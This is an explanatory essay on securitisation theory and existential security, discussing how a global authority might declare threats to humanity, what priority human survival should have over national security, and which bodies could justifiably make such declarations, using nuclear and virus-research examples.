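# A global authority over threats to humanity: who could decide, what priority it would have, and how it could be created

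## How does an issue become a matter of security?

A global authority over threats to humanity would be an international body with the recognised right to decide that a danger threatens human survival, and to have that decision take precedence over what states do for their own security. No such body exists. States hold most of the power to treat an issue as a matter of survival, and they use it mainly to protect themselves. People who propose such a body usually have in mind nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence, all dangers that cross borders and that no state can remove alone.

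Whether a global authority over threats to humanity is possible depends partly on what it means to treat an issue as a security matter. The Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, gave an influential account of this process, which they call securitisation. Someone presents an issue as a threat to survival, others accept this, and measures outside ordinary politics become possible.

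### The steps of a security claim

For much of the twentieth century, scholars and officials used "security" to mean the defence of the state, chiefly by military means. By the 1980s some researchers wanted the word to cover poverty, pollution and human rights as well. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver warned that calling pollution a security problem frames it in terms of threat and defence and puts the state in charge of the response, which may not help. Wæver proposed studying what people do when they use the word. The philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that some utterances are actions, such as saying "I do" at a wedding. Wæver treated "security" as a speech act of this kind. An official who calls something a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it.

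Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built this idea into a general framework in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out its parts. A securitising actor, usually someone in authority such as a minister, declares that something threatens the survival of a referent object. The referent object is whatever is said to be in danger and to have a claim to survive. It is often a state, but sometimes an industry, a religious community or the climate. The actor then demands extraordinary measures, which break or suspend the rules that normally bind those in power. This attempt, called a "securitising move", succeeds if its audience accepts it. The audience is the people whose agreement the actor needs, such as voters, a parliament or other members of the elite. If they refuse, the issue stays in ordinary politics, where people argue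 about it and trade it off against other things.

The American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 went through every step. The securitising actor was President George W. Bush, who called the attacks acts of war and told Americans that their freedom and way of life were under attack. The referent object was therefore the United States as a political community, although within days Bush also called the struggle civilisation's fight. The extraordinary measures included military force abroad and wider surveillance at home. Congress was the audience whose formal consent mattered most. On September 14 it authorised the use of force with a single dissenting vote across both chambers, and in October it passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's powers to monitor communications.

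Road crashes, like terrorist attacks, kill civilians suddenly and violently, but they kill far more people. Terrorist attacks caused about 5,300 deaths a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004, while crashes caused about 150,000 a year in 56 countries alone. Yet governments deal with road deaths through speed limits, vehicle standards and insurance. According to Critical Legal Thinking, people accept these deaths as a given, and nobody in power has used them to justify suspending civil rights.

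Securitisation theory explains how security claims work, but it contains no test for which threats are real. The comparison therefore does not show that terrorism was a false alarm or that governments ought to declare an emergency on the roads. A security claim can succeed even if it is false. The review article *'Securitization' revisited* begins with the example of Bush persuading a majority of Americans, before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, that Saddam Hussein held usable weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors who searched the country afterwards found no such stockpile. An accurate warning may also fail because nobody with the power to act accepts it, and this error is more worrying where human survival is concerned.

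### What counts as acceptance

The audience is the weakest part of the original theory. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde required its acceptance but left it unclear who belongs to it and how a researcher could tell that it had agreed, and Wæver has since conceded that the term needs a better definition. *'Securitization' revisited* partly fixes this by separating moral support from a formal mandate. Drawing on work by Paul Roe, it notes that in 2003 British Prime Minister Tony Blair failed to win over the public on Iraq but obtained the agreement of Parliament, which was enough for the invasion to go ahead. The review calls the group whose consent empowers the actor the "enabling audience". For a danger to all of humanity, world public opinion might supply the moral support, but governments would have to supply the mandate.

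Audiences can also withdraw their consent. For decades the communist governments of Eastern Europe met unrest by invoking the security of the system, and their own officials and party members fell into line. On Wæver's reading, this stopped working in 1989 because nobody in the ruling elite wanted to issue the call to order. Wæver welcomed such failures. Security claims let those in power change the rules in their own favour, so Wæver generally preferred desecuritisation, which means moving an issue back from emergency treatment to ordinary political bargaining. Anyone who wants a world body to have the power to make such claims has to answer the worry of the theory's founders that it will be misused.

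Later critics thought this account too theatrical. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (2008), objected that it concentrates on the speech of dominant actors and on the single moment at which they intervene. Much security work involves no such speech. Vuori, in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), describes Didier Bigo's research on European security professionals, whose everyday practices link separate issues, so that unease about terrorism carries over to migration without anyone having to argue that migrants are dangerous. A shared database or screening procedure can have this effect. If that is right, an international body might shape what counts as a threat as much through its reporting rules and inspection routines as through any declaration.

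### Claims made for all of humanity

In 1995 Wæver doubted that the concept of security could be extended beyond the state. National security, Wæver wrote, was an established practice with its own institutions and literature, whereas "international security" had no comparable tradition and made sense only by contrast with national security. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver concluded that the theory had neglected claims about objects larger than any state, such as those underlying the American "war on terror" and the growing environmental movement. They used the term macrosecuritisation for securitisation in which the referent object is a civilisation, the international order or humanity as a whole.

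According to *Securing our Survival (SOS)* (Dalaqua, 2013), Buzan and Wæver defined a macrosecuritisation partly by its size and partly by its aim of bringing together and coordinating many smaller claims. In the Cold War, their clearest case, governments on both sides reinterpreted local quarrels as parts of one contest between East and West, and the larger claim determined how much attention the smaller ones received. Buzan and Wæver compared such claims by the level of the referent object, the number of policy areas they reach, and the support they win from the relevant audience. A claim with little support can still be a macrosecuritisation, but not a powerful one.

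They had a reason for their earlier neglect. The 2009 article recalls the school's view that most security claims arise at the middle level of world politics, among states and similar groups, because such groups can easily present each other as threats. Claims at the level of the whole system have a harder time finding an audience, since humanity has no outside rival whose hostility might unite it. Some of the dangers it faces, such as climate change, are also intended by nobody, whereas Wæver had already noted that security politics conventionally concerns one will trying to override another. Vuori adds that national claims usually draw on one society's memories and fears, while a global claim must appeal to people well beyond any single society.

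Buzan and Wæver thought that universalist beliefs could make up some of this deficit, since people who share an ideology can come to share an enemy. This may be why two of the four macrosecuritisations they proposed, the Cold War and the war on terror, had human adversaries. The other two were climate change and the campaign against nuclear weapons, where the appeal is based on physical danger to everyone.

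The audience for the anti-nuclear campaign accepted only part of its claim. The securitising actors were citizens' groups, the referent object was humanity, and the measure they demanded was the elimination of all nuclear weapons. Dalaqua recounts that governments came to treat the spread of these weapons to more countries as a threat, and created treaties and controls to limit it. This suited the United States and the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep their military lead. But the campaigners failed to persuade the nuclear powers to disarm. In 1996 the UN General Assembly called on all states to begin negotiating a convention to ban and eliminate nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers were not obliged to comply, and they kept nuclear deterrence in their defence doctrines.

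A national government in the same position would usually have had emergency powers to use. Vuori points out that most legal systems contain provisions for a national emergency, so a successful claim that one exists gives officials defined powers. A declaration of global emergency generally gives nobody any powers, although Vuori thinks that the pandemic declarations of the World Health Organization (WHO) might have that potential.

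### Existential security

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, wanted to change the purpose of security policy. His *Existential Security* (2020) starts from threats that originate in human activity and could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to human extinction. He argued that the two existing approaches, human security (the safety of individuals) and national security (the survival of the state), are inadequate for these threats. Existential security is policy that aims to ensure the survival of humanity.

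Sears held that pursuing national security can make the danger to humanity worse, so existential security differs from it in more than scale. Scholars call the mechanism the security dilemma. A state that fears its rival builds more weapons, and the rival, unable to tell whether these are for defence or attack, builds more in turn. Each government has acted sensibly by the standard of national security, but both populations and the rest of the world are now more exposed to nuclear war. By the standard of humanity's survival, the arsenals themselves are the problem. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) therefore argues that existential security probably requires abolishing nuclear weapons, which few defence ministries in nuclear-armed states would accept as a definition of safety.

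Sears assumed that the logic of security stays the same when humanity takes the place of the state. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt this. They question who gets to define "humanity", and they distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and looming, and the emergency can end when the threat does, whereas a risk is a possible future harm, often distant and uncertain, with no obvious end. Exceptional measures against risks could therefore spread widely and last indefinitely. They also suspect that using the word "security" would bring in the habits of national security, and that a planetary security policy might bring with it the idea of a planetary state. This seems a fair warning about how to design such a policy, but it does not refute Sears's point about the arms race, which holds whether or not one uses the word "security".

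### Authority, and two ways of holding it

Sears also observed, in a dissertation abstract reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, that no world body has the authority and the capabilities to "speak" and "do" security for humanity, which leaves the matter to the great powers. International authority is the recognised right of an international body to make decisions that bind states, including states that did not agree to the particular decision. The General Assembly lacked this authority when it called for a nuclear weapons convention.

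Authority differs from force, which is the capacity to compel, with or without the right to do so. An occupying army has force, while the International Court of Justice has no army but its judgments bind the states that are parties to a case. Authority also differs from influence. A scientific panel may change what governments do by informing them, but a government that ignores its report breaks no obligation. A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people believe that it does. A body can hold legal authority under a treaty even if much of the world considers it unfair, and a widely trusted body may have no power to bind anyone.

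States can set up such authority in two main ways. They pool it when they give up their individual vetoes and decide by majority vote, so that each government is bound even by decisions it voted against. The UN Security Council is a partial example. Nine of its fifteen members can adopt a decision that binds every UN member, but any of the five permanent members can veto it. States delegate authority when they hand a decision to officials or judges who do not take instructions from any government. The Director-General of the WHO, for example, decides whether an outbreak counts as an international emergency, though this is a much narrower power than ordering states to act on that finding.

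The choice between pooling and delegation affects who would have to be convinced by a claim about human survival. Under pooling, it would be governments, each of which answers for its own country's security and may vote accordingly. Delegation would leave the decision to officials who are somewhat less exposed to those pressures but still depend on the same governments for money, information and enforcement.

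Anyone proposing a global authority over threats to humanity therefore has to answer three questions. What would it mean for the survival of humanity to have priority over national security, and would that priority be absolute? Who should decide that a threat exists, and what would give them the right? And how could the authority be created, by treaty or otherwise, when it would limit the power of the states that would have to accept it?

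## What would priority over other security concerns mean?

The claim that humanity's survival should have priority over national security could mean that governments should deal with survival first, that survival should count for more when the two conflict, or that one body's orders should prevail over those of national governments. An argument for one of these positions does not establish the others.

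Priority can mean a place at the top of the agenda, great weight in decisions, or the power to make the final decision, and each can exist without the others. Heads of government can put pandemics at the top of a summit's agenda and then spend the money on tanks instead. Flood defence may carry great weight in a national budget without reaching a summit. A body can also have the final word on something that hardly anyone considers urgent. When two states ask the International Court of Justice to draw a sea boundary between them, its judgment binds both, even if the waters matter little. Similarly, obligations under the UN Charter override those under other treaties, but this does not determine how much weight a government must give to human survival.

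### Why survival goes to the top of the agenda

In securitisation theory, Wæver defines a security problem as something that can undercut the political order within a state and so change the premises of every other question. A government has to deal with it before anything else, because a state that loses its sovereignty no longer decides its own taxes or schools. Wæver compares this to war as the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz described it, where each side's first logical step is to commit all its forces, since the winner will dictate what happens afterwards.

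This is a good argument for attending to threats to humanity, but a weaker one for putting unlimited effort into preventing them. Everything a person values may depend on staying alive, yet people accept the risk of driving to work. States likewise accept some danger of conquest rather than spend their whole national income on defence. Even if nothing else matters once humanity is gone, a measure that only slightly improves the odds of survival may not be worth taking.

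The argument can't settle a conflict between a state's survival and humanity's, because both sides can use it. Humanity's survival looks more basic, since human extinction would end every state, while humanity has outlived many states. But the two dangers are rarely equally likely or near. A government that expects an invasion next month can reply that it must survive the invasion before it can do anything about a catastrophe that may never happen.

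Wæver's definition creates a further difficulty because it concerns the survival of the state as a sovereign unit. A body that could overrule governments on defence would reduce their sovereignty, so officials could present the global authority as a security threat before it issued any orders.

### Strict, weighted and threshold priority

Suppose an international body proposes a rule limiting some class of weapons. The rule would cut the yearly chance of human extinction from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would also raise one state's yearly chance of military defeat from 1% to 2%, because that state relies on the weapons more than its rival does. These figures are invented, and any estimates a government had would be much less precise.

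Strict priority means serving one aim first, however much that harms other aims. A decision-maker who gives strict priority to humanity accepts the rule, while one who gives it to the state rejects it. Although extinction would destroy the state too, the rule would still raise the state's combined yearly chance of defeat or extinction from about 1.3% to about 2.2%.

Under weighted priority, one aim counts for more than the others, but they can still outweigh it. The rule lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and raises the risk of defeat by 1 percentage point, so it is worth accepting only if extinction is more than ten times as bad as defeat.

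That ratio is less demanding than it sounds. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. No state except India and China has even a tenth that many inhabitants, so for any other state, extinction would kill more than ten times as many people as a defeat that killed everyone in the state. Even a government that cared only about its own citizens should accept the rule if defeat would harm them less than a tenth as much as killing them all. It will refuse if it regards defeat as the death of the nation, which is how defeat is usually presented in national securitisation. Sometimes this is accurate, as when the enemy intends genocide. But Japan and Germany were completely defeated in 1945, and within a generation Japan and West Germany were rich and largely self-governing.

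Threshold priority combines the two approaches. Human survival comes strictly first while the danger is above a certain line, and below it decision-makers weigh survival against other things. If the line is at 0.25% a year, they must accept the rule whatever the sacrifice, because it brings the risk below the line. They would have to weigh a second rule that would cut the risk further, from 0.2% to 0.1%, against its drawbacks. This approach keeps emergency treatment for the gravest dangers, but much depends on where the line is and who measures the risk. A government that disliked the first rule could escape strict priority by arguing that the true risk was 0.24%.

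Governments would argue about such numbers, because nobody can calculate the risk of human extinction from past cases. Estimates depend on models, near misses and judgement. The state's analysts might think that the rule would cut the extinction risk only to 0.29%, or even raise it to 0.35% by weakening deterrence and making war more likely. The table shows how each kind of priority would apply to these estimates. In every case, the extinction risk starts at 0.3% and the chance of defeat doubles from 1% to 2%.

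| Kind of priority | Extinction risk falls to 0.2% | Falls only to 0.29% | Rises to 0.35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, for humanity | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Strict, for the state | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Weighted | Accept if extinction is more than 10 times as bad as defeat | Accept if extinction is more than 100 times as bad | Reject |
| Threshold at 0.25% | Accept | Accept | Reject |

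Under strict priority for humanity, only the direction of a rule's effect matters, not its size. A trivial improvement justifies the same sacrifice as a large one, and a forecast that the rule will backfire is enough reason to reject it. Officials would then argue about forecasts rather than values, and whoever produced the official forecast would have much of the power. Weighting makes it easier to compromise between forecasts. If officials thought the 0.2% and 0.29% estimates equally likely to be right, the expected cut would be 0.055 percentage points, and they would accept the rule if they considered extinction more than about eighteen times as bad as defeat.

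### Bostrom's argument for an enormous weight

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that preventing extinction should be given very great weight. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to permanently destroy most of its potential for a good future. He borrows a comparison from another philosopher, Derek Parfit, between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger than the difference between peace and the war with survivors, because survivors could rebuild and most of human history might still lie ahead. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the war with survivors.

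Bostrom estimated how many future lives are at stake. Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years. If a billion people lived on it for that long, each for about a century, there would be 10^16 future lives, or ten million billion. Cutting the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives in expectation (the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability). In the worked example, losing 10^16 lives is 200 million times as bad as the death of everyone in a state of 50 million people. With a ratio that large, weighted priority gives the same answer as strict priority for humanity in almost any case a government is likely to meet.

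Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which says that people acting out of impartial concern should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He did not regard this as an absolute principle, since people have other moral aims. The rule is about how much weight to give to preventing existential catastrophe, so someone could accept it while denying that any international body should be able to overrule a government.

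Critics doubt that anyone should act on such small probabilities. Nobody can check whether a measure cuts the risk of extinction by one part in a hundred million, yet on Bostrom's arithmetic an official who claimed that it did could justify enormous sacrifices. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands a victim's wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a negligible chance of receiving it seems worth the money. Bostrom's case need not depend on tiny risks. The 2013 paper reports that people who had studied the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20%, though on largely subjective grounds. But an authority would choose between particular measures, and the effect of any one of them might still be tiny and impossible to verify.

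The figure of 10^16 also matters only to people who think that failing to bring someone into existence is a loss comparable to a death. Many philosophers reject this, and on their view extinction is terrible mainly because it kills everyone alive at the time. In the example, extinction would still be 160 times as bad as the death of all 50 million people in the state, which is enough reason to accept the rule but not to excuse every sacrifice. Bostrom thought that uncertainty about values strengthened the case for preventing extinction, because if humanity survives, it can keep working out what it should value.

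Another objection comes from MacAskill and Assadi (2026), who share Bostrom's concern for the distant future. In *Beyond existential risk*, they argue that maxipok assumes most possible futures are either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible, so that avoiding catastrophe is almost all that matters. They argue that people can also substantially change the long-term future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in. If they are right, the design of a global authority matters as well as the risk it removes, because the authority itself could become locked in.

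Reducing one threat to humanity can also increase another. More nuclear power stations might slow climate change but spread materials and skills that help states build nuclear weapons. Worldwide surveillance might catch someone engineering a deadly virus, but it might also help a tyranny become permanent. A permanent tyranny could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition even if nobody died. Giving strict priority to humanity's future doesn't settle such choices, because that future is at risk either way, so someone has to compare the probabilities. If each threat had its own body and every body was entitled to come first, a higher body would have to settle their disputes.

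### The nuclear weapons opinion of 1996

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court answered in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion. The opinion is not binding, but it is perhaps the closest a world court has come to ruling on a conflict between the survival of a state and the survival of humanity.

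The fourteen judges found unanimously that no rule specifically authorises nuclear weapons, and that any use must comply with the law of armed conflict. That law forbids attacking civilians and using weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets, and the Court thought the use of nuclear weapons was "scarcely reconcilable" with it. By eleven votes to three, the judges also found that international law contained no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons.

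The judges then split seven to seven on the central paragraph, which passed on the casting vote of the Court's president, Judge Bedjaoui. In it, the Court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" break the law of armed conflict, but said it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Its main reasons for leaving this open were that every state has a fundamental right to survival and that a considerable part of the world had followed a policy of deterrence for many years.

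The seven judges who voted against the paragraph had incompatible reasons. Judges Weeramantry and Koroma thought using nuclear weapons was always unlawful. Weeramantry argued that no credible legal system could permit an act that might destroy the civilisation to which the system belonged. Judge Guillaume held that the law cannot deprive a state of its last means of survival. Judge Higgins considered it unnecessary and legally wrong to leave the question open, while Judge Oda would have declined to give an opinion at all. Judge Shahabuddeen asked whether the state or humanity should give way if a state could not defend itself without endangering the human species. He thought the Court could and should have given a definite answer.

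Several of these opinions resemble the kinds of priority in the worked example, although the judges were interpreting law rather than comparing probabilities. Weeramantry's position is close to strict priority for humanity, and Guillaume's to strict priority for the state. Judge Fleischhauer, who voted for the paragraph, regarded humanitarian law and self-defence as principles of equal rank. He would have allowed nuclear weapons as a last resort within extremely narrow limits, which is a form of weighing. Vice-President Schwebel's position is something like a threshold, because he defended deterrence but did not accept that a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons on a scale that might make much of the earth uninhabitable.

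The judges also disagreed about what the Court's silence meant. Bedjaoui wrote that it would be very rash to rank the survival of a state above that of humanity without hesitation, and that the Court's uncertainty did not amount to permission. Guillaume concluded that where the law gives no guidance, states remain free to act as they think fit. Koroma objected that the opinion let the states that might use these weapons judge for themselves whether they were allowed to.

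The opinion only partly tests the conflict between a state's survival and humanity's, because the General Assembly had asked about every use of nuclear weapons, even of a single small weapon that would not endanger humanity as a whole. Much of the reasoning therefore concerns civilians and neutral countries rather than extinction. Although the judges could not say which survival should take priority, they agreed unanimously that states are obliged to negotiate nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

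### The case for desecuritisation

A body that gave the right weight to human survival could still do harm by the way it governed. Wæver quotes the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that whoever is responsible for peace and defence must also judge what threatens them and what means to use. A world body with that right would decide when its own powers applied.

The COVID-19 pandemic showed the drawbacks of treating a threat as an emergency. Many governments closed schools and restricted gatherings, including protests, within days. Some of these measures saved lives, but legislatures and courts had little time to examine them, and people who questioned them could seem to be risking other people's lives. In ordinary politics, parents, doctors and shopkeepers might have bargained for shorter closures in return for more testing. Under strict priority, they would have had no bargaining power,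 because no loss elsewhere can count against the protected aim.

For reasons like these, Wæver wanted "less security, more politics!" The slogan came from European détente, the easing of tension between East and West in the 1970s and 1980s. Communist governments in Eastern Europe regarded almost any contact between their citizens and the West as dangerous. The West German chancellor Willy Brandt tried to reassure them by accepting the existing order in Europe for the time being. If these governments had less to fear, they would have less excuse for repression, and diplomats could negotiate over which contacts counted as interference and which were normal. Wæver thinks this strategy softened the Eastern regimes and helped to make change possible, though he does not claim that it caused the revolutions of 1989.

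Détente is only one case, and it involved governments that feared each other and their own citizens. Its lesson applies quite well to arms races, because reassurance can reduce a danger that comes from fear, but it does not apply to a virus.

Wæver drew on Richard Moss in doubting that the state should be put in charge of environmental dangers. Daniel Deudney had pointed out that security thinking also encourages people to divide the world into "us" and "them", and Wæver added that this can distract them from their own contribution to the damage. Buzan accepted that the security label mobilises people and signals what is urgent, but thought that making producers, consumers and tax officials count environmental costs might achieve more in the long run than giving the state emergency powers. More recently, Guzzini (2025), in *Foregrounding politics*, proposes putting political processes at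 the centre of research on climate and security, as part of an effort to recast the subject as one of peace.

The case for desecuritisation depends on whether ordinary politics can deal with the danger. Removing the security label takes away a pretext from rulers who invoke security to protect themselves, but it may leave people exposed when a danger is real and bargaining is too slow. Governments have bargained over climate change for more than thirty years, and greenhouse gas concentrations have kept rising.

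### Governing risks without an emergency

Governments can also treat a danger as a standing concern without treating it as an emergency. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, calls the process of turning an issue into a matter of risk "riskification" and argues that it differs from securitisation. Security politics in the usual sense deals with direct threats, while risk politics deals with the conditions that make harm possible and leads to long-term precautionary governance. Corry developed the idea by critically examining work that had suggested climate change was already securitised.

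In the nuclear case, an incoming missile is a threat, and the conditions behind it include weapons on high alert, unreliable warning systems and stocks of weapons-grade uranium. In a pandemic, the threat is the outbreak, and the conditions include poor laboratory safety and hospitals with no spare beds. A government can work on these conditions for decades through inspections, budgets and safety standards, without suspending the ordinary rules. A regulator doing this work would routinely weigh costs against benefits, so weighted priority suits it better than strict priority.

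Like securitisation theory, Corry's account has no test for which dangers are serious. Morsut and Engen therefore compare it with risk governance, which treats risks as real features of the world, in *Interfacing Risk Logic, Riskification, and Risk Governance*. An international body would also need some of that approach to decide which dangers deserved its money and inspectors.

Corry recognised that risk politics has its own dangers. Hobson and Corry worry about open-ended emergency measures against risks, and cite Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019) as an example. This is the idea that some future invention could make mass destruction so easy that civilisation would probably not survive without far stronger policing and global governance. They think the hypothesis leads to surveillance of the whole planet and to policing people before they have done anything. The benefits of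 the precautionary approach therefore depend on keeping its measures under ordinary law, with courts that can strike them down and legislatures that can refuse to fund them.

Precautionary governance also does not resolve the conflict between humanity's survival and a state's own. The weapons rule in the worked example is a standing precaution that needs no declaration of emergency. The state that faces twice the chance of defeat would have the same reason to reject the rule whether a regulator or an emergency committee issued it.

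## Who may declare a threat to all of humanity?

The German jurist Carl Schmitt began *Political Theology* (1922) with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." The exception is an emergency so grave that someone must suspend the constitution to save the state. Schmitt thought a constitution could name the person who decides, but could not specify in advance what counts as such an emergency or how to deal with it. On this view, known as decisionism, whoever makes that judgement holds the highest power in the state, whatever powers the law gives parliaments and courts in normal times.

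*Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), a collection of short essays, describes how Schmitt used his theory about who really decides in an emergency against parliamentary government and the League of Nations. By 1934 he was also using it to excuse whatever that person did. After Hitler had dozens of opponents killed that year, Schmitt defended him in an article called "The Führer Protects the Law".

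Securitisation theory draws partly on Schmitt's account, as Michael Williams argued in *Words, Images, Enemies* (2003). In both, security concerns survival, no rule settles beforehand what threatens it, and whoever succeeds in declaring a threat can set ordinary rules aside. But Williams thought securitisation theory differed somewhat from Schmitt's account because it requires an audience to accept the claim. A speaker who must persuade an audience has to give reasons, which the audience can examine and reject.

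Schmitt also underestimated how well the law can limit emergency powers. In the Roman Republic, a consul could name a dictator to deal with an emergency, usually on the Senate's advice, so the official who declared the emergency did not normally receive the powers. The dictator could serve for no more than six months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, German regional governments restricted gatherings under an existing pandemic law, and courts sometimes ruled against them. Such safeguards can fail. Sulla and Julius Caesar both held the Roman dictatorship without the old time limit, and *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) lists the routine use of emergency powers among the things that turned the Republic into an empire.

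Humanity has no constitution of this kind and no government to apply one. Jens Steffek, in an essay for Heupel and colleagues, suggests that Schmitt would probably have denied that international organisations have real power over their members, because they cannot coerce those members. The organisations' authority depends on governments recognising it.

Humanity also lacks a single public that could accept or reject the claim. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, in the same collection, recalls the negotiations over Greek debt in 2015. Greece's finance minister said that voters had given his government a mandate to oppose the loan conditions, and his German counterpart replied, "It is my mandate against yours." A 2012 survey in Germany had found 61% against bailouts and 28% in favour. Each minister represented his own voters, but neither answered to Europeans as a whole. This happened even in the European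 Union, which has an elected parliament and a common court, whereas the world has no elected parliament.

### Six candidates and one case

To compare the bodies that might decide, suppose virologists discover how to alter common animal viruses so that they spread easily between people. Thirty laboratories in eight countries take up the method, most of them hoping to design vaccines before an outbreak. Specialists' estimates of the chance that an escape or an attack kills most of humanity within ten years range from one in a hundred to one in a hundred thousand. An international body declares the research a threat to humanity and orders every laboratory to stop, destroy its altered viruses and admit inspectors. Two of the eight governments refuse, and one says it needs the research to defend itself against a rival's biological weapons.

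| Who decides | Claim to decide | What it knows | Whom it answers to | How it could err or be captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great powers | They can enforce the order | Intelligence reports and their own laboratories' work | Their own voters or ruling party | They stop rivals' research and exempt their own |
| A council of states | Other states have authorised it to act for them | What governments choose to share | The governments on the council | A member blocks action against itself or an ally |
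| UN General Assembly | Every member state has a vote | Reports from governments and UN officials | Governments, elected or not | States without laboratories give up other people's research, or trade their votes |
| Expert body | It understands the science | The research and its dangers in detail | Whoever appoints and funds it | Members protect their own field, or present their values as findings |
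| International court | It is independent and bound by law | Evidence from the parties and their experts | The law, though governments choose the judges | It rules too late, or has no clear law to apply |
| Citizens' assembly | Members drawn by lot resemble the public | What the organisers' chosen experts teach it | Nobody, once it has dissolved | Organisers slant the question or the evidence |

Whether a council of states would be an alternative to rule by the great powers depends on its voting rules. Johnstone (2024) points out that the UN cannot authorise military action against any of the Security Council's five permanent members, because each has a veto. If one of the two refusing governments were a permanent member, it could veto the order. Without the veto, a majority could outvote that government, but the government would still have its laboratories and its army.

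Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its population. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. States with less than a tenth of the world's population could form a two-thirds majority. A vote to halt the research would be useful evidence that many governments wanted a halt, but it would not show that most people did.

Experts have stopped dangerous research before. In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. Researchers largely complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. The scientists had noticed the danger early and acted before any government did. But most of those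 who decided had a professional interest in the research, and the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. The WHO's Director-General, who consults a committee of experts before declaring a health emergency, is more detached but has much weaker powers than the invented body.

A court is better placed to review a declaration than to make one. The International Court of Justice took about nineteen months to answer the General Assembly's question about nuclear weapons, and left the hardest part unresolved. A virus could spread around the world in far less time. Judges could still decide afterwards whether the body that declared the threat had exceeded its powers.

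Cremer and Kemp favour citizens' assemblies, partly because they think diverse groups make better judgements. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used a mathematical model to show that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. In the model, everyone has the same goal, but people in the research case may disagree about which risks are worth taking. A fairly chosen assembly would have a good claim to settle that disagreement, but a weaker claim to estimate how often viruses escape.

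No candidate has all the qualities the job needs, but the job can be divided among several. Experts could raise the alarm, a council of states could order a temporary halt, a court could review the order, and an assembly could advise on whether to extend it. If the halt expired unless the council renewed it, a deadlock would end the halt rather than prolong it. This would partly answer Schmitt, because the power to declare an exception would no longer include the power to continue it.

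### When is a declaration justified?

A well-designed body could still make a bad declaration. In *Symposium introduction*, the political scientist Rita Floyd summarises the tests from her 2019 book *The Morality of Security*. She adapted them from just war theory, a centuries-old body of thought about limits on when and how states may fight. She thinks only a real threat can justify breaking the rules, so she adds a test of whether the threat is real, which the Copenhagen School left out.

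Floyd's theory sets five conditions for starting an emergency response. One is that there must be an existential threat with a sufficiently high probability. Floyd's summary gives no figure, and the specialists' estimates in the research case differ by a factor of a thousand. A one-in-a-hundred chance that most people will die seems high enough, but one in a hundred thousand might not be. Another condition is that the thing being protected, called the referent object, must deserve protection. A political order qualifies only if it meets a minimum of its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders, while human beings qualify because they are valuable in themselves.

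The securitising actor must sincerely intend to protect what it claims to protect. A government that supports the halt because its own laboratories are losing the race fails this condition, even if the halt is a good idea. The expected good must also exceed the expected harm, and only protection from the threat counts as a good. The body must therefore weigh the lives a halt might save against the lives that would have been saved by vaccines the halt kept from being discovered, but it cannot count the money governments would save by closing laboratories as a benefit.

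Finally, the emergency response must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives. If a complete ban would drive the research into secret sites, governments might do better to license the safest laboratories and close the rest. Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that bans can work. During the Vietnam War the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt its enemy's supply lines, and a 1976 convention against hostile environmental modification seems to have curtailed further research. But rainmaking was never a very promising weapon, so governments gave up less by banning it than they would by abandoning a possible defence against disease.

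Once the emergency has begun, officials must act only against the threat, do as little harm as possible and respect a limited set of human rights. Inspectors could enter virus laboratories, for example, but could not use the order to read every biologist's email. When the threat has gone, the authorities must end the emergency measures, ideally with a public announcement, and try to repair the damage, perhaps by compensating scientists who lost their work.

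Ending the halt may be the hardest part, because a method stays known once it is published. Fiona de Londras, a legal scholar who responded to Floyd's book, describes a similar problem in counterterrorism. After September 2001, the Security Council required all states to make changes to their criminal law that it intended to last. She doubts that a theory about exceptional measures can deal with powers that governments never meant to be temporary. A permanent ban on altered viruses might be sensible, but it would have to be justified as ordinary law.

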